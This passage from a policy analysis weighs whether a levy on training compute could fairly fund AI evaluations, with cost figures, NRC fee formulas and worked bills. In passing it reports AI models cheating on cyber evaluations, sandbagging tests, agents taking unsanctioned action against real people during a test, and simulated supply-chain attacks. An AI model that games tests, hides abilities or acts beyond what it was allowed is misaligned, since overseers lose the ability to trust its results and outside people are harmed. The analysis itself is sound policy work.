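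DSIT paid the security training company Hack The Box £590,500 under a similar contract, *Cyber Range Scenarios for Critical National Infrastructure* (2025). The published requirements for the two contracts describe networks, tasks and graders in some detail, but don't mention the size of the models AISI would test.

AISI also buys research and advice. Under DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the research organisation Rethink Priorities UK won a £5 million contract, twice the initial estimate. The contract covers research as well as evaluations, so its value can't be converted into a cost per model. Under *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), DSIT paid the technology company Faculty £298,630 to help AISI understand how people might attack safeguards and how developers can defend them. Evaluators can use that knowledge on many models.

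Evaluators can also reuse cyber ranges. The AI Security Institute ran an earlier range, The Last Ones, on at least six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per run. It later used the same range on open-weight models. By the end of 2025, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. If it used a £999,600 range on 30 models, construction would cost about £33,000 per model.

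Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol the same sets of challenges. On the easy challenges in its FrontierCyber set, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges, so Irregular can still use the set to measure a stronger model without writing new ones.

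Human baselines are another expense that evaluators can spread over many models. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, compares models with 71 attempts by human experts. At up to eight hours each, these attempts may have taken as many as 568 hours. METR can compare later models with the same attempts, regardless of training compute, until the tasks become too easy.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one full run of PaperBench, in which a model has to replicate 20 research papers, at about $9,500. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or roughly $500 for each combination. Models' performance varies between runs, and running all the tests eight times to get reliable results would cost about $320,000.

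Some evaluation costs don't depend on the model being tested. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and gets 24 hours on a chip for each. The chips cost about $2,700 for any model, which was roughly half of the total of about $5,500 for testing OpenAI's o1-preview.

### What makes one model dearer to run than another

The price of running a model on a test is simple to write down:

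running cost = number of tokens × price per token

The price per token is partly linked to training compute. By the earlier approximations, training takes about 6 × P × D operations and producing a token afterwards takes about 2 × P, where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling P doubles both figures, but doubling D doubles only the training compute, so evaluators would pay no more to run the model.

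The clearest evidence that bigger models cost more to test comes from a 2022 study in which Stanford researchers put 30 models through the same 42 scenarios. The charge for using a model ranged from $85 to $10,926, although these prices include the companies' profit margins. The most expensive, J1-Jumbo, had 178 billion parameters. Among the open models, two of about that size needed the most chip time, up to 4,200 hours compared with 540 for the least demanding.

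Developers have since weakened the link between training compute and the cost of running a model by training smaller models on more data and by using sparse designs. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compares two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, but it needs only about 1.4 times as many operations per token because it has 5.1 billion active parameters compared with 3.6 billion. The gap in hosting costs may be wider, because the larger model has more than five times as many total parameters to store in memory. Those costs are still unlikely to differ by anywhere near nine times, though a levy per training operation would charge nine times as much for the larger model.

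The number of tokens can even fall as training compute rises. In the same analysis, models trained with about 10^25 operations reached a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using 111,300 tokens. Models with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The smaller models' tokens would probably be cheaper, so the gap in dollars would be narrower. An evaluator testing the most a small model can do may still have to let it work for much longer.

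Evaluators' choices also affect how much an evaluation costs. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, one agent running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another running GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. The agents used different software as well as different models, so the ninefold difference in cost has more than one cause. In another experiment, the cost of running identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the researchers set up the agents.

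Better statistics can further reduce the cost of testing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores. The reduction may be smaller in tests for dangerous abilities, where a single rare success can matter, and the tool requires more data when the success rate is below 1%.

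Evaluators can also expect the price of a given level of performance to keep falling. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that it has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Ruiloba Portilla finds a median of 73-fold a year for one collection of benchmarks, though that figure changes a lot with the method. Meanwhile, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At a constant rate per operation, the charge for a frontier model would grow just as fast, while running last year's tests on a model that performs at last year's level would become much cheaper.

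Testing the argument directly would require many models with known evaluation costs and training compute, to see whether the two rise together. Few such cases exist because developers rarely publish their compute and evaluators rarely publish their costs. The two GPT-6 models can be compared on what they cost to run on Zero Energy, but the compute for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain by a factor of almost seven. GPT-6.2 Astra cost 61% less to run, yet it has the higher cumulative compute if it is the same model with further training, as its name suggests. For the gpt-oss pair, the ratio of compute is available, but the comparison gives tokens and scores instead of dollars. These two incomplete pairs can't establish a trend in either direction, but they do show that a large difference in compute needn't mean a similar difference in cost.

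### Three awkward cases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to the company's announcement, they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

A compute levy would charge Anthropic once for the training that the two products share. Evaluators could also measure most of the model's abilities once, with the safeguards off, as AISI did on Zero Energy. But they would have to examine two sets of safeguards. If each took six person-weeks, as the attack on OpenAI's monitoring system did, the second would add six person-weeks of work without adding any training compute. A fee per product would instead charge Anthropic twice for capability tests that evaluators had to run only once.

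Specialised biology models are awkward for a compute-based charge because they can be small and still need expert attention. In an October 2026 study on its blog, AISI examined whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes open-weight protein models safe. It found the method effective, but people might be able to undo it with further training.

At the hypothetical rate of $28 million per 10^26 operations, the developer of a biology model that took 10^24 operations to train would owe $280,000, while the developer of a general-purpose model that took 5 × 10^26 would owe $140 million. The larger model would need testing in more risk areas. In biology, though, both models might need the same specialists, the same questions and perhaps the same laboratory trial, and that work would not cost 500 times as much for the larger model.

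The reverse happens when a developer trains a large model that turns out to be similar to one evaluators already know. A new run of 3 × 10^26 operations would cost another $84 million at the same rate, although evaluators could reuse their tests and perhaps stop early. They would still have to test the model to learn that it was similar. Two models with similar scores may also behave differently. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models, which a test of ability alone might not have revealed.

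### Harder tests for more capable models

A defender of the argument could say this focuses too much on the price of a single run. More capable models make existing tests useless, must be tested on longer tasks and may be better at hiding what they can do. Since the most capable models generally take a lot of compute to train, their developers cause most of the extra work.

AISI's experience in 2026 supports much of this. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder ranges, and OpenAI's models solved the hardest, Zero Energy, the first time AISI tried it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". The range had taken five months to build, and the newest models could already pass it every time. A replacement would probably have to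 be larger and better defended.

Tasks are getting longer as well. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that most evaluations limit how much computing an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. The Decoder reports that newer models gain more from the extra tokens. AISI found that when models had 50 million tokens, the length of task they could complete was doubling every 40 to 50 days, instead of every 67 to 91. Evaluators who kept last year's limit would therefore underestimate this year's models by more than they underestimated last year's.

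Longer runs cost more, but from a low starting point. Some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. A run of 500 million tokens would cost about $1,150 at the $2.30 per million that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged on Zero Energy. Fifty repetitions would cost $57,500, which is a lot for a university group but little for a fund of $84 million. Extra budget is also worth paying for only up to a point. The AI Security Institute found that the cost per success on difficult challenges first falls as the budget grows and then rises, because the additional tokens go to runs that have already failed.

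Concealment by models may prove more expensive to deal with, because people have to investigate it. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators can't take a pass at face value. It has also tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide an ability. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its testing environment and says there is more to do. This work takes skilled staff time that weaker models wouldn't have required.

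The total cost of evaluating frontier models will probably grow as the models improve, and over several years it may well grow alongside the compute used to train them. But a levy has to divide that cost among developers in a particular year, and compute is only a rough guide to capability, which drives the extra evaluation work. For example, OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so under a levy on each training operation it would have paid less for the newer model, regardless of how much testing that model needed.

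Even perfect information about capability might not settle who caused a cost. An Anthropic model was the first to complete the range The Last Ones, which made the range less useful for measuring the best models. AISI then built a harder range, which OpenAI's models were the first to solve. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI expects to test other companies' models in future. One could charge the cost of building the new range to Anthropic for outgrowing the old one, to OpenAI for using the new one first, or to every company whose models AISI later tests on it. One could also divide the cost in proportion to training compute, but that would need a justification other than who caused the cost.

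### Reactor fees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to decide how much its fees should depend on reactor size. It recovers much of its budget from the companies it regulates, and charges them the same annual fee for each operating power reactor, whatever its size. In late 2008, NRC staff recognised that this could be unfair to small modular reactors, a planned type that would produce much less power. A company might install several on one site and, under the existing method, owe the full fee for each.

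In *Variable Annual Fee Structure for Small Modular Reactors* (2016), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a sliding scale after reviewing alternatives. The fee depends on thermal power, the amount of heat a reactor's licence allows it to produce. A 1990 federal law requires the NRC to divide its fees "fairly and equitably", and the agency reasoned that charging small reactors the standard fee could break that law.

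The formula is in eCFR's *§ 171.15 Annual fees*, part of the official online collection of US federal regulations. It uses three amounts, here from the 2025 fiscal year:

- a = $96,800, the annual fee for a non-power facility such as a research reactor
- b = $211,400, the average of a and the $326,000 fee for storing spent fuel or decommissioning a reactor
- c = $5,319,000, the standard fee for a power reactor

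If T is the total thermal power of the small reactors on a site, in megawatts, the fee is:

- up to 20 megawatts: a
- from 20 to 250: a + (b − a) × (T − 20) / 230
- from 250 to 2,000: b + (c − b) × (T − 250) / 1,750
- from 2,000 to 4,500: c

These formulas give the following annual fees:

| Thermal power of the site | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | $96,800 |
| 100 megawatts | about $137,000 |
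| 250 megawatts | $211,400 |
| 1,000 megawatts | about $2.4 million |
| 2,000 to 4,500 megawatts | $5.3 million |

Between 250 and 2,000 megawatts, each additional megawatt adds about $2,900 to a site's fee. Below 250, it adds only about $500. The fee doesn't jump at the boundaries, so a company gains little by staying just under one. The fee also depends on the site's total power, so the number of reactors or licences makes no difference. A levy on a developer's total compute would have the same advantage over a charge on each model.

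The fee stops resembling a levy per operation once it reaches its maximum, which equals the flat fee that existing power reactors pay. Sites with 2,000 and 4,000 megawatts therefore pay the same. The agency lowered the fee for small reactors without raising it for the largest ones. A developer well below the frontier would pay less under a comparable AI levy, but the few companies at the frontier might all pay the maximum, even if one used twice as much compute as another.

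The annual fee also covers only the work that serves many reactors at once, such as research and rule-making. The NRC charges separately for licensing and inspection, so it doesn't need to show that a reactor with twice the thermal power takes twice as long to inspect. An evaluation fund could divide its costs in a similar way. It would bill each developer for the staff time and tokens used to evaluate its models, and use compute, or some other measure of size, only to share out the cost of building ranges and collecting human baselines. Evaluators would have to keep time records for each model, which is much easier than verifying how many operations went into training it.

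## Compute as a measure of capability, risk and ability to pay

A levy can be based on something other than how much work evaluation takes. Insurers charge more to customers who are more likely to cause a loss, income taxes take more from people who can afford to pay more, and governments tax tobacco partly to make people smoke less. Any of these reasons could be used to support a compute levy, but each requires compute to measure something different.

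### Charging for risk

The argument from risk treats the levy as a kind of insurance premium:

1. The more compute a developer uses to train a model, the more capable the model is.
2. The more capable a model is, the more harm it could do.
3. Developers whose models could do more harm should pay more towards the testing that guards against it.

The first premise has the best evidence. During pre-training, a model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Researchers have found that loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly tend to reach lower loss.

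A scaling law doesn't justify charging in proportion to compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that performance grows as a power of compute. In one of their examples the power is one half, so doubling performance takes four times as much compute, and a levy per operation would cost the developer four times as much. Harm may grow faster than performance, but nobody seems to have measured how the two are related well enough to set a price by it.

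Compute is also a worse guide to a model's capabilities than to its loss. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. Evaluators mostly care about particular tasks, such as breaking into a network.

The same study finds that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, because developers now gain more from reinforcement learning, synthetic data and giving models longer to work on an answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, including difficult science questions, although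 OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute.

### A filter and a price

In 2024, Leonie Koessler and Lennart Heim, who later co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, defended compute thresholds. They argued that compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. But they called it an imperfect proxy for risk, and said regulators should use it to find models that deserve a closer look, not to decide on its own what a developer must do about them.

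Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that no one knows enough about which abilities appear at which scale to justify fixed thresholds. She recommended thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, and a risk index that combines compute with other measures.

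Hooker and Heim disagree about thresholds, but neither position gives much support to charging per operation. A threshold used as a filter only has to put models in roughly the right order. Erben and colleagues recommend using one to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and note that it needn't be perfect because the European Commission can designate a model it misses. A price per operation also has to reflect how much riskier one model is than another. If one developer used five times as much compute as another, the regulator would need a reason to think that its model was about five times as risky. A levy also has no second stage for correcting the first estimate, unless the law adds one.

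The strongest reply is that the alternatives are rough too. Charging every developer an equal share would imply that a model just over the threshold is as risky as the largest in the world, which is probably less accurate than charging by compute. This supports charging larger developers somewhat more, perhaps in bands, but not doubling the charge each time compute doubles.

### The same capability for less compute

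Ratios are even harder to defend between models from different years, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Estimates of how fast this happens vary enormously:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.
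- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability halves every two months.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the whole range as threefold to sixtyfold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a common method that starts with a level of capability and finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. If there are at least three such models, the researchers fit a line through them, and its slope gives the rate of improvement. With so few points, the estimate can be badly wrong, and Epoch AI mentions one line that implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Epoch AI also warns that the estimates don't fully capture improvements in training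 after pre-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

Suppose that a certain dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to reach today, so that a developer would owe $28 million at the hypothetical rate. If the rate stayed the same, the charge for a new model with that capability would fall like this:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Charge after one year | Charge after two years |
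|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $9.3 million | $3.1 million |
| Tenfold | $2.8 million | $280,000 |
| Sixtyfold | $470,000 | $7,800 |

An insurer wouldn't cut a premium by 90% in a year if the danger hadn't changed.

Supporters of the charge can reply that the leading developers would still have large bills because, as Erben and colleagues note, the industry has tended to put efficiency gains into larger models instead of using less compute. The gains may also be larger for the developers that use the most compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales: the switch from an older design to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. Replacing the older design with a modern transformer gave a gain of about 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 ×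 10^16. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold in the US state laws, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

The other reply is that a developer catching up with an existing capability adds less risk than the one that reached it first. A commenter made this point about a proposal by Sammet and Wale for a tax on large training runs. The commenter argued that carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it, but that training another model like ChatGPT barely changes the risk of catastrophe once a more powerful model exists. The commenter suggested charging only for models at least, say, 30% of the size of the most advanced one. The argument is less convincing for a developer that releases its weights, because the release could give anyone a dangerous ability that previously existed only in models with strong safeguards.

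### From capability to harm

The second premise, that more capable models could do more harm, is plausible but leaves out important factors. A capability becomes less dangerous as people build defences against it, and two developers with equally capable models may differ greatly in how careful they are.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI labs that divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The risk of catastrophe rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. At first, each lab spends 50% of its compute on capability research and 5% on safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When Gan requires each lab to spend 25% on safety, the labs put the other 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers, but the chance of catastrophe still falls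 to about 54%.

In that scenario, a lab would pay 50% more under a levy on capability research for the same computing capacity, even though the danger had fallen. The probabilities are illustrative assumptions, and Gan also reports results for a starting risk of 25%. The example still shows that a premium based on only one cause of the risk can rise while the risk falls.

### Measuring capability directly

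Charging for capability itself would avoid some of these problems, but there is no agreed way to measure it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice between ten equally likely ones.

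Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who led some of the early work on scaling laws, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The first criticism also applies to compute, since compute predicts loss better than it predicts anything else.

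Benchmarks don't produce a single ranking either. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists scores from September 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall capability index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Under a levy based on capability, each company would have lobbied for the index on which its model scored lower.

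A charge on measured capability would also reward developers for not finding out what their models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this objection to laws that would apply only to models with known dangerous properties. A charge on compute avoids this problem, because a developer can't lower its operation count by testing its models less thoroughly.

### Charging those who can afford it

Compute is expensive, and the argument from ability to pay is that the developers who use the most of it must therefore have the most money and should pay the largest share.

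Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, the $84 million that IFP wants for CAISI would be about 0.2% of the company's yearly spending on compute and infrastructure.

But this shows what a company spends rather than what it has left. In the earlier example, Developer B would owe ten times as large a share of its revenue as Developer A. A young company like B may also have the least money just after its first large training run, when the bill arrives.

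One could reply that B must have raised a lot of money to train the model at all, and that investors would include the levy in their plans. The strength of this reply depends on the size of the levy relative to the cost of training. It also assumes that B paid the usual price for its compute. Jensen and colleagues note that cloud companies regularly offer cheaper compute to particular developers, and cite Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. A developer could therefore have access to a lot of compute without much cash.

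Companies that give their models away pose another difficulty. If a levy at the hypothetical rate had applied from the first operation, Meta would have owed about $11 million for its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, which it could easily have paid from its advertising income. A non-profit that trained the same model would have owed the same amount. Faivre and Cen distinguish the firm that legally owes a tax from the people who bear its cost, since firms often pass taxes on through higher prices. A developer that gives its weights away has no customers to pass a levy on to, as a company selling access to its model does.

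If the charge were based on revenue instead, the non-profit would pay nothing, even though evaluators might have more reason to test its model before release because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

Compute has one advantage over profit. Multinational companies can record their profits in low-tax countries, as Irwin and colleagues point out, but this doesn't change how many operations a training run took. Revenue is also harder to move than profit, and a law can count the revenue of the whole corporate group, as California's does. If the aim is to charge companies according to what they can afford, a financial measure seems better than compute.

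### Why some prefer spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for regulating companies instead of models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They also mention the option of counting only spending on compute.

They think this kind of trigger would need fewer updates because frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can keep track of the companies more easily. A high enough figure also spares small companies. The trigger avoids many disputes about how to count compute. For example, if one model discovers a more efficient design, the regulator doesn't have to decide whether some of that model's compute should count toward a second model built on the design.

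Their other reason is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each trained with little compute. The company's total spending reflects more of this activity than the number of operations used to train its largest model.

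The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers also depend on spending and revenue, mainly to spare smaller companies. But a levy based on spending would track wealth poorly, for the same main reason as one based on compute. A start-up that spends $1 billion of its investors' money may be poorer than a profitable company that spends half as much. Charging by total research spending would also make safety research more expensive, unless the law exempted it.

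### Making large training runs dearer

Some people would welcome a compute levy because it discourages large training runs. They argue that these runs endanger everyone while the developer bears only part of the risk, so it trains more than it would if it had to pay for the rest. A charge equal to that unpaid cost would make it train less. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who wrote about such charges in 1920. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, list the number of operations a company uses as one possible base, though their concerns are pollution and access to computing.

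A levy to fund evaluation needs a different rate from a corrective tax. The fund would set its rate by dividing its budget by the number of operations it expected developers to perform, and Faivre and Cen advise keeping such rates as low as the budget allows. To set a corrective tax, the government would have to estimate the harm from an extra operation, which nobody knows how to do. The aims of funding evaluation and discouraging training also conflict over time, because if the charge discouraged training, the evaluators' income would fall whether or not they had less to test.

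Rates can differ widely. Sammet and Wale propose a tax to slow progress towards AI that matches people at most tasks. In its simplest form, the tax is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so by the architecture formula it is roughly a tax on training compute. Their example is a $1 billion charge on ChatGPT, which they describe as having 175 billion parameters. The charge is about 200 times what they say ChatGPT cost to train. GPT-3, which also has 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. For that amount of compute, a $1 billion charge is equivalent to more than $300 billion per 10^26 operations, over 10,000 times the hypothetical funding rate.

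Irwin and colleagues rate several AI taxes in a table, and give a FLOP tax "high" for both ease of auditing and risk to innovation. Their preferred token tax gets "high" for auditing and "low" for innovation risk, because it would fall on the final use of AI rather than its development. They based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement, and their worked example of a FLOP tax concerns running models rather than training them. Someone who wants to slow frontier training might see the risk to innovation as the tax's purpose, but a levy that only needs to pay evaluators should keep that risk small.

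Higher compute prices might not make AI safer even if they did slow it down. Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy compute at a single price and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

When developers are identical, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Here θ measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance rises, α measures how quickly safety improves with the compute spent on it, and β measures the same for performance. Safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster.

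If α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise makes every developer halve its compute for both performance and safety, performance falls by 29%. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41%, because weaker models are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the loss of safety work outweighs that benefit. Nobody knows the true value of θ. A levy that exempted safety work would probably have better results than these, since it would raise the price of only one of the two uses, but regulators would then have to tell the two uses apart.

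Developers could also respond by becoming more efficient. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US export controls on advanced chips had this effect in China, where DeepSeek came close to the leading models at a fraction of the computing cost. They regard that as a success, and it is one for reducing pollution, but it could backfire for safety because better methods eventually spread. *The Closing Window* warns that as training becomes more efficient, people will be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. A high enough charge on operations might make this happen sooner.

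A levy at the funding rate would probably have little effect on the speed of AI development in either direction. Gan's model has no compute charge, but it covers a policy with a similar purpose, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six AI and chip companies agreed under the Accord in September 2026 to internal controls and outside audits. In the model, the audits can make development safer but don't slow it, because each lab still gains as much from getting ahead. A binding limit on every lab's research, by contrast, would lengthen the model's most dangerous period from 18 months to 69. If only one of three labs kept to that limit, risk would fall by 27% as much as it would if all three did, so a heavy tax that reached only some of the leading developers would probably also achieve less than its supporters hope.

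A government that wanted to slow training could limit it directly. The commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal thought that taxes suit problems with billions of polluters, and that requiring permission for the largest models would be simpler when there are perhaps five serious contenders.

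## From operations to invoices: formulas and worked bills

Different reasons for charging by compute lead to different formulas. If the risk from a developer's models grows in proportion to its compute, a developer that uses ten times as much compute should pay ten times as much. If risk grows more slowly than compute, that developer should pay less than ten times as much. To see how much the bills could differ, suppose a fund has to raise $100 million a year for evaluation from five invented developers (Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Oak). In the past year they used 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30 units of training compute, respectively, where a unit is 10^26 operations.

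These totals are large but plausible. Cedar's 5 units are about what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 alone. Oak would need about 240,000 H100 chips running all year at 40% utilisation, roughly a sixth of the capacity of the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of.

### Four ways to share $100 million

Each formula gives every developer a score and divides the budget in proportion to the scores:

bill = $100 million × developer's score / sum of all scores

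The score can be the number of units, its square root, the base-10 logarithm of the number of operations divided by 10^25, or simply 1 for everyone. Elm's 10 units, for example, have a square root of 3.16. The five square roots add up to 13.29, so Elm pays 23.8% of the budget. The bills, in millions of dollars, are:

| Developer | Units | Proportional | Square root | Logarithm | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
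| Ash | 1 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 20 |
| Birch | 2 | 4.2 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 20 |
| Cedar | 5 | 10.4 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Elm | 10 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 23.6 | 20 |
| Oak | 30 | 62.5 | 41.2 | 29.2 | 20 |

Elm's bill hardly depends on the formula, so the dispute would mostly be between Oak and the three smallest developers.

Charging in proportion to compute means treating every operation as equally responsible for the need to evaluate, much as a carbon tax charges the same for every tonne. Charging by the square root of compute makes sense if the aim is to charge for performance and if doubling performance takes four times the compute, as in the example from Jensen and colleagues. Under the square root, Oak pays 5.5 times as much as Ash instead of 30 times.

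Under the logarithmic formula, each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the bill, about $3.6 million. This is fair if each doubling also improves a model's capability by the same amount. Some evidence supports this. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, while frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year. But training methods also improved over that period, so compute alone may not explain the rise.

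Equal shares make sense if all five developers create the need for the same tests. They also fit the evidence on workload best, because the cost of building a test is not directly linked to training compute.

Every formula except the proportional one would charge two companies less if they counted as one. If Ash and Birch merged, their combined square-root bill would fall from $18.2 million to $13.7 million. For the same reason, these formulas should be applied to each company's total compute rather than to each model separately. Suppose Oak's 30 units were spread over 30 small models and each of the other developers had trained one model. If the square root were taken separately for every model, Oak would owe $79 million instead of $41 million for the same amount of compute.

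### What a reporting error is worth

Under the European Commission's 30% margin, Oak could report 23.1 units when the true number was 30. Under the proportional formula, its bill would fall by $6.3 million, and the other four developers would make up the difference, with Elm paying $3.5 million more and Cedar $1.7 million more. Oak would save $3.1 million under the square-root formula, about $1 million under the logarithmic formula, and nothing under equal shares.

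Honest mistakes can also raise a bill. If Oak reported 42.9 units, the highest figure the margin allows, its proportional bill would rise by $7.9 million. Two careful engineers could therefore produce bills for the same year's training that differ by $14 million.

If Ash underreported by the same percentage as Oak, it would save $1.2 million under the logarithm and $0.5 million under the proportional formula. A regulator using the logarithm would therefore have less reason to worry about the largest developer's figures but more reason to check the smallest one's.

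Oak could get from 30 units to 23.1 by lowering its reported utilisation from 40% to 31%. Irwin and colleagues address a similar problem with their token tax. They propose charging a company a standard amount, based on average use, if auditors can't verify its token count, an idea they take from Norway's "norm taxes". An evaluation fund could likewise apply a standard utilisation to a developer's chips and hours whenever the developer's own figure lacked good evidence. This would overcharge a developer whose utilisation was lower than the standard, as it often is in reinforcement learning, but the developer could avoid that by keeping better records.

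### A fixed budget or a fixed price

The law could set a price per operation instead of dividing a fixed budget. In the example, a price of about $2.1 million per unit ($100 million divided by 48 units) would produce the same first-year bills as the proportional formula. The $28 million per unit in earlier examples was much higher because only two developers, with 3 units between them, were sharing CAISI's $84 million.

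The two designs diverge once compute grows. If all five developers used four times as much compute the next year, a fixed price would raise $400 million, even if the evaluators' needs hadn't changed. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, the fund would collect $500 million a year later and $2.5 billion the year after that.

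That trend describes the largest training runs, and total training compute across all developers may grow more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the fund would collect $250 million after one year and $625 million after two.

Growth in the compute used for the largest runs may slow as well. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier models has grown by about 1.4 times a year, but that runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

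A fixed price can also raise too little. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. Suppose Oak also paused a run and used 15 units instead of 30. At the fixed price, the fund would collect only $69 million, in a year when evaluators might well have more to look into. With a fixed budget, it would still collect $100 million, but Elm's bill would rise from $20.8 million to $30.3 million because Oak had paused.

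Underreporting also saves a developer more under a fixed price than under a fixed budget. With a fixed price, leaving out 6.9 units would save Oak $14.4 million, and the fund would lose all of it. With a fixed budget, Oak would save only $6.3 million, because the smaller total raises the price of the units it reports.

The main advantage of a fixed price is that developers can work out their bills without knowing how much compute their rivals will use. A fixed-budget levy could offer nearly the same certainty by dividing next year's budget according to last year's verified totals, so that each developer would know its bill before the year began. A new company would pay nothing in its first year, and a company that had stopped training would still get a final bill. Both problems seem minor compared with a fund that has five times as much money as it needs.

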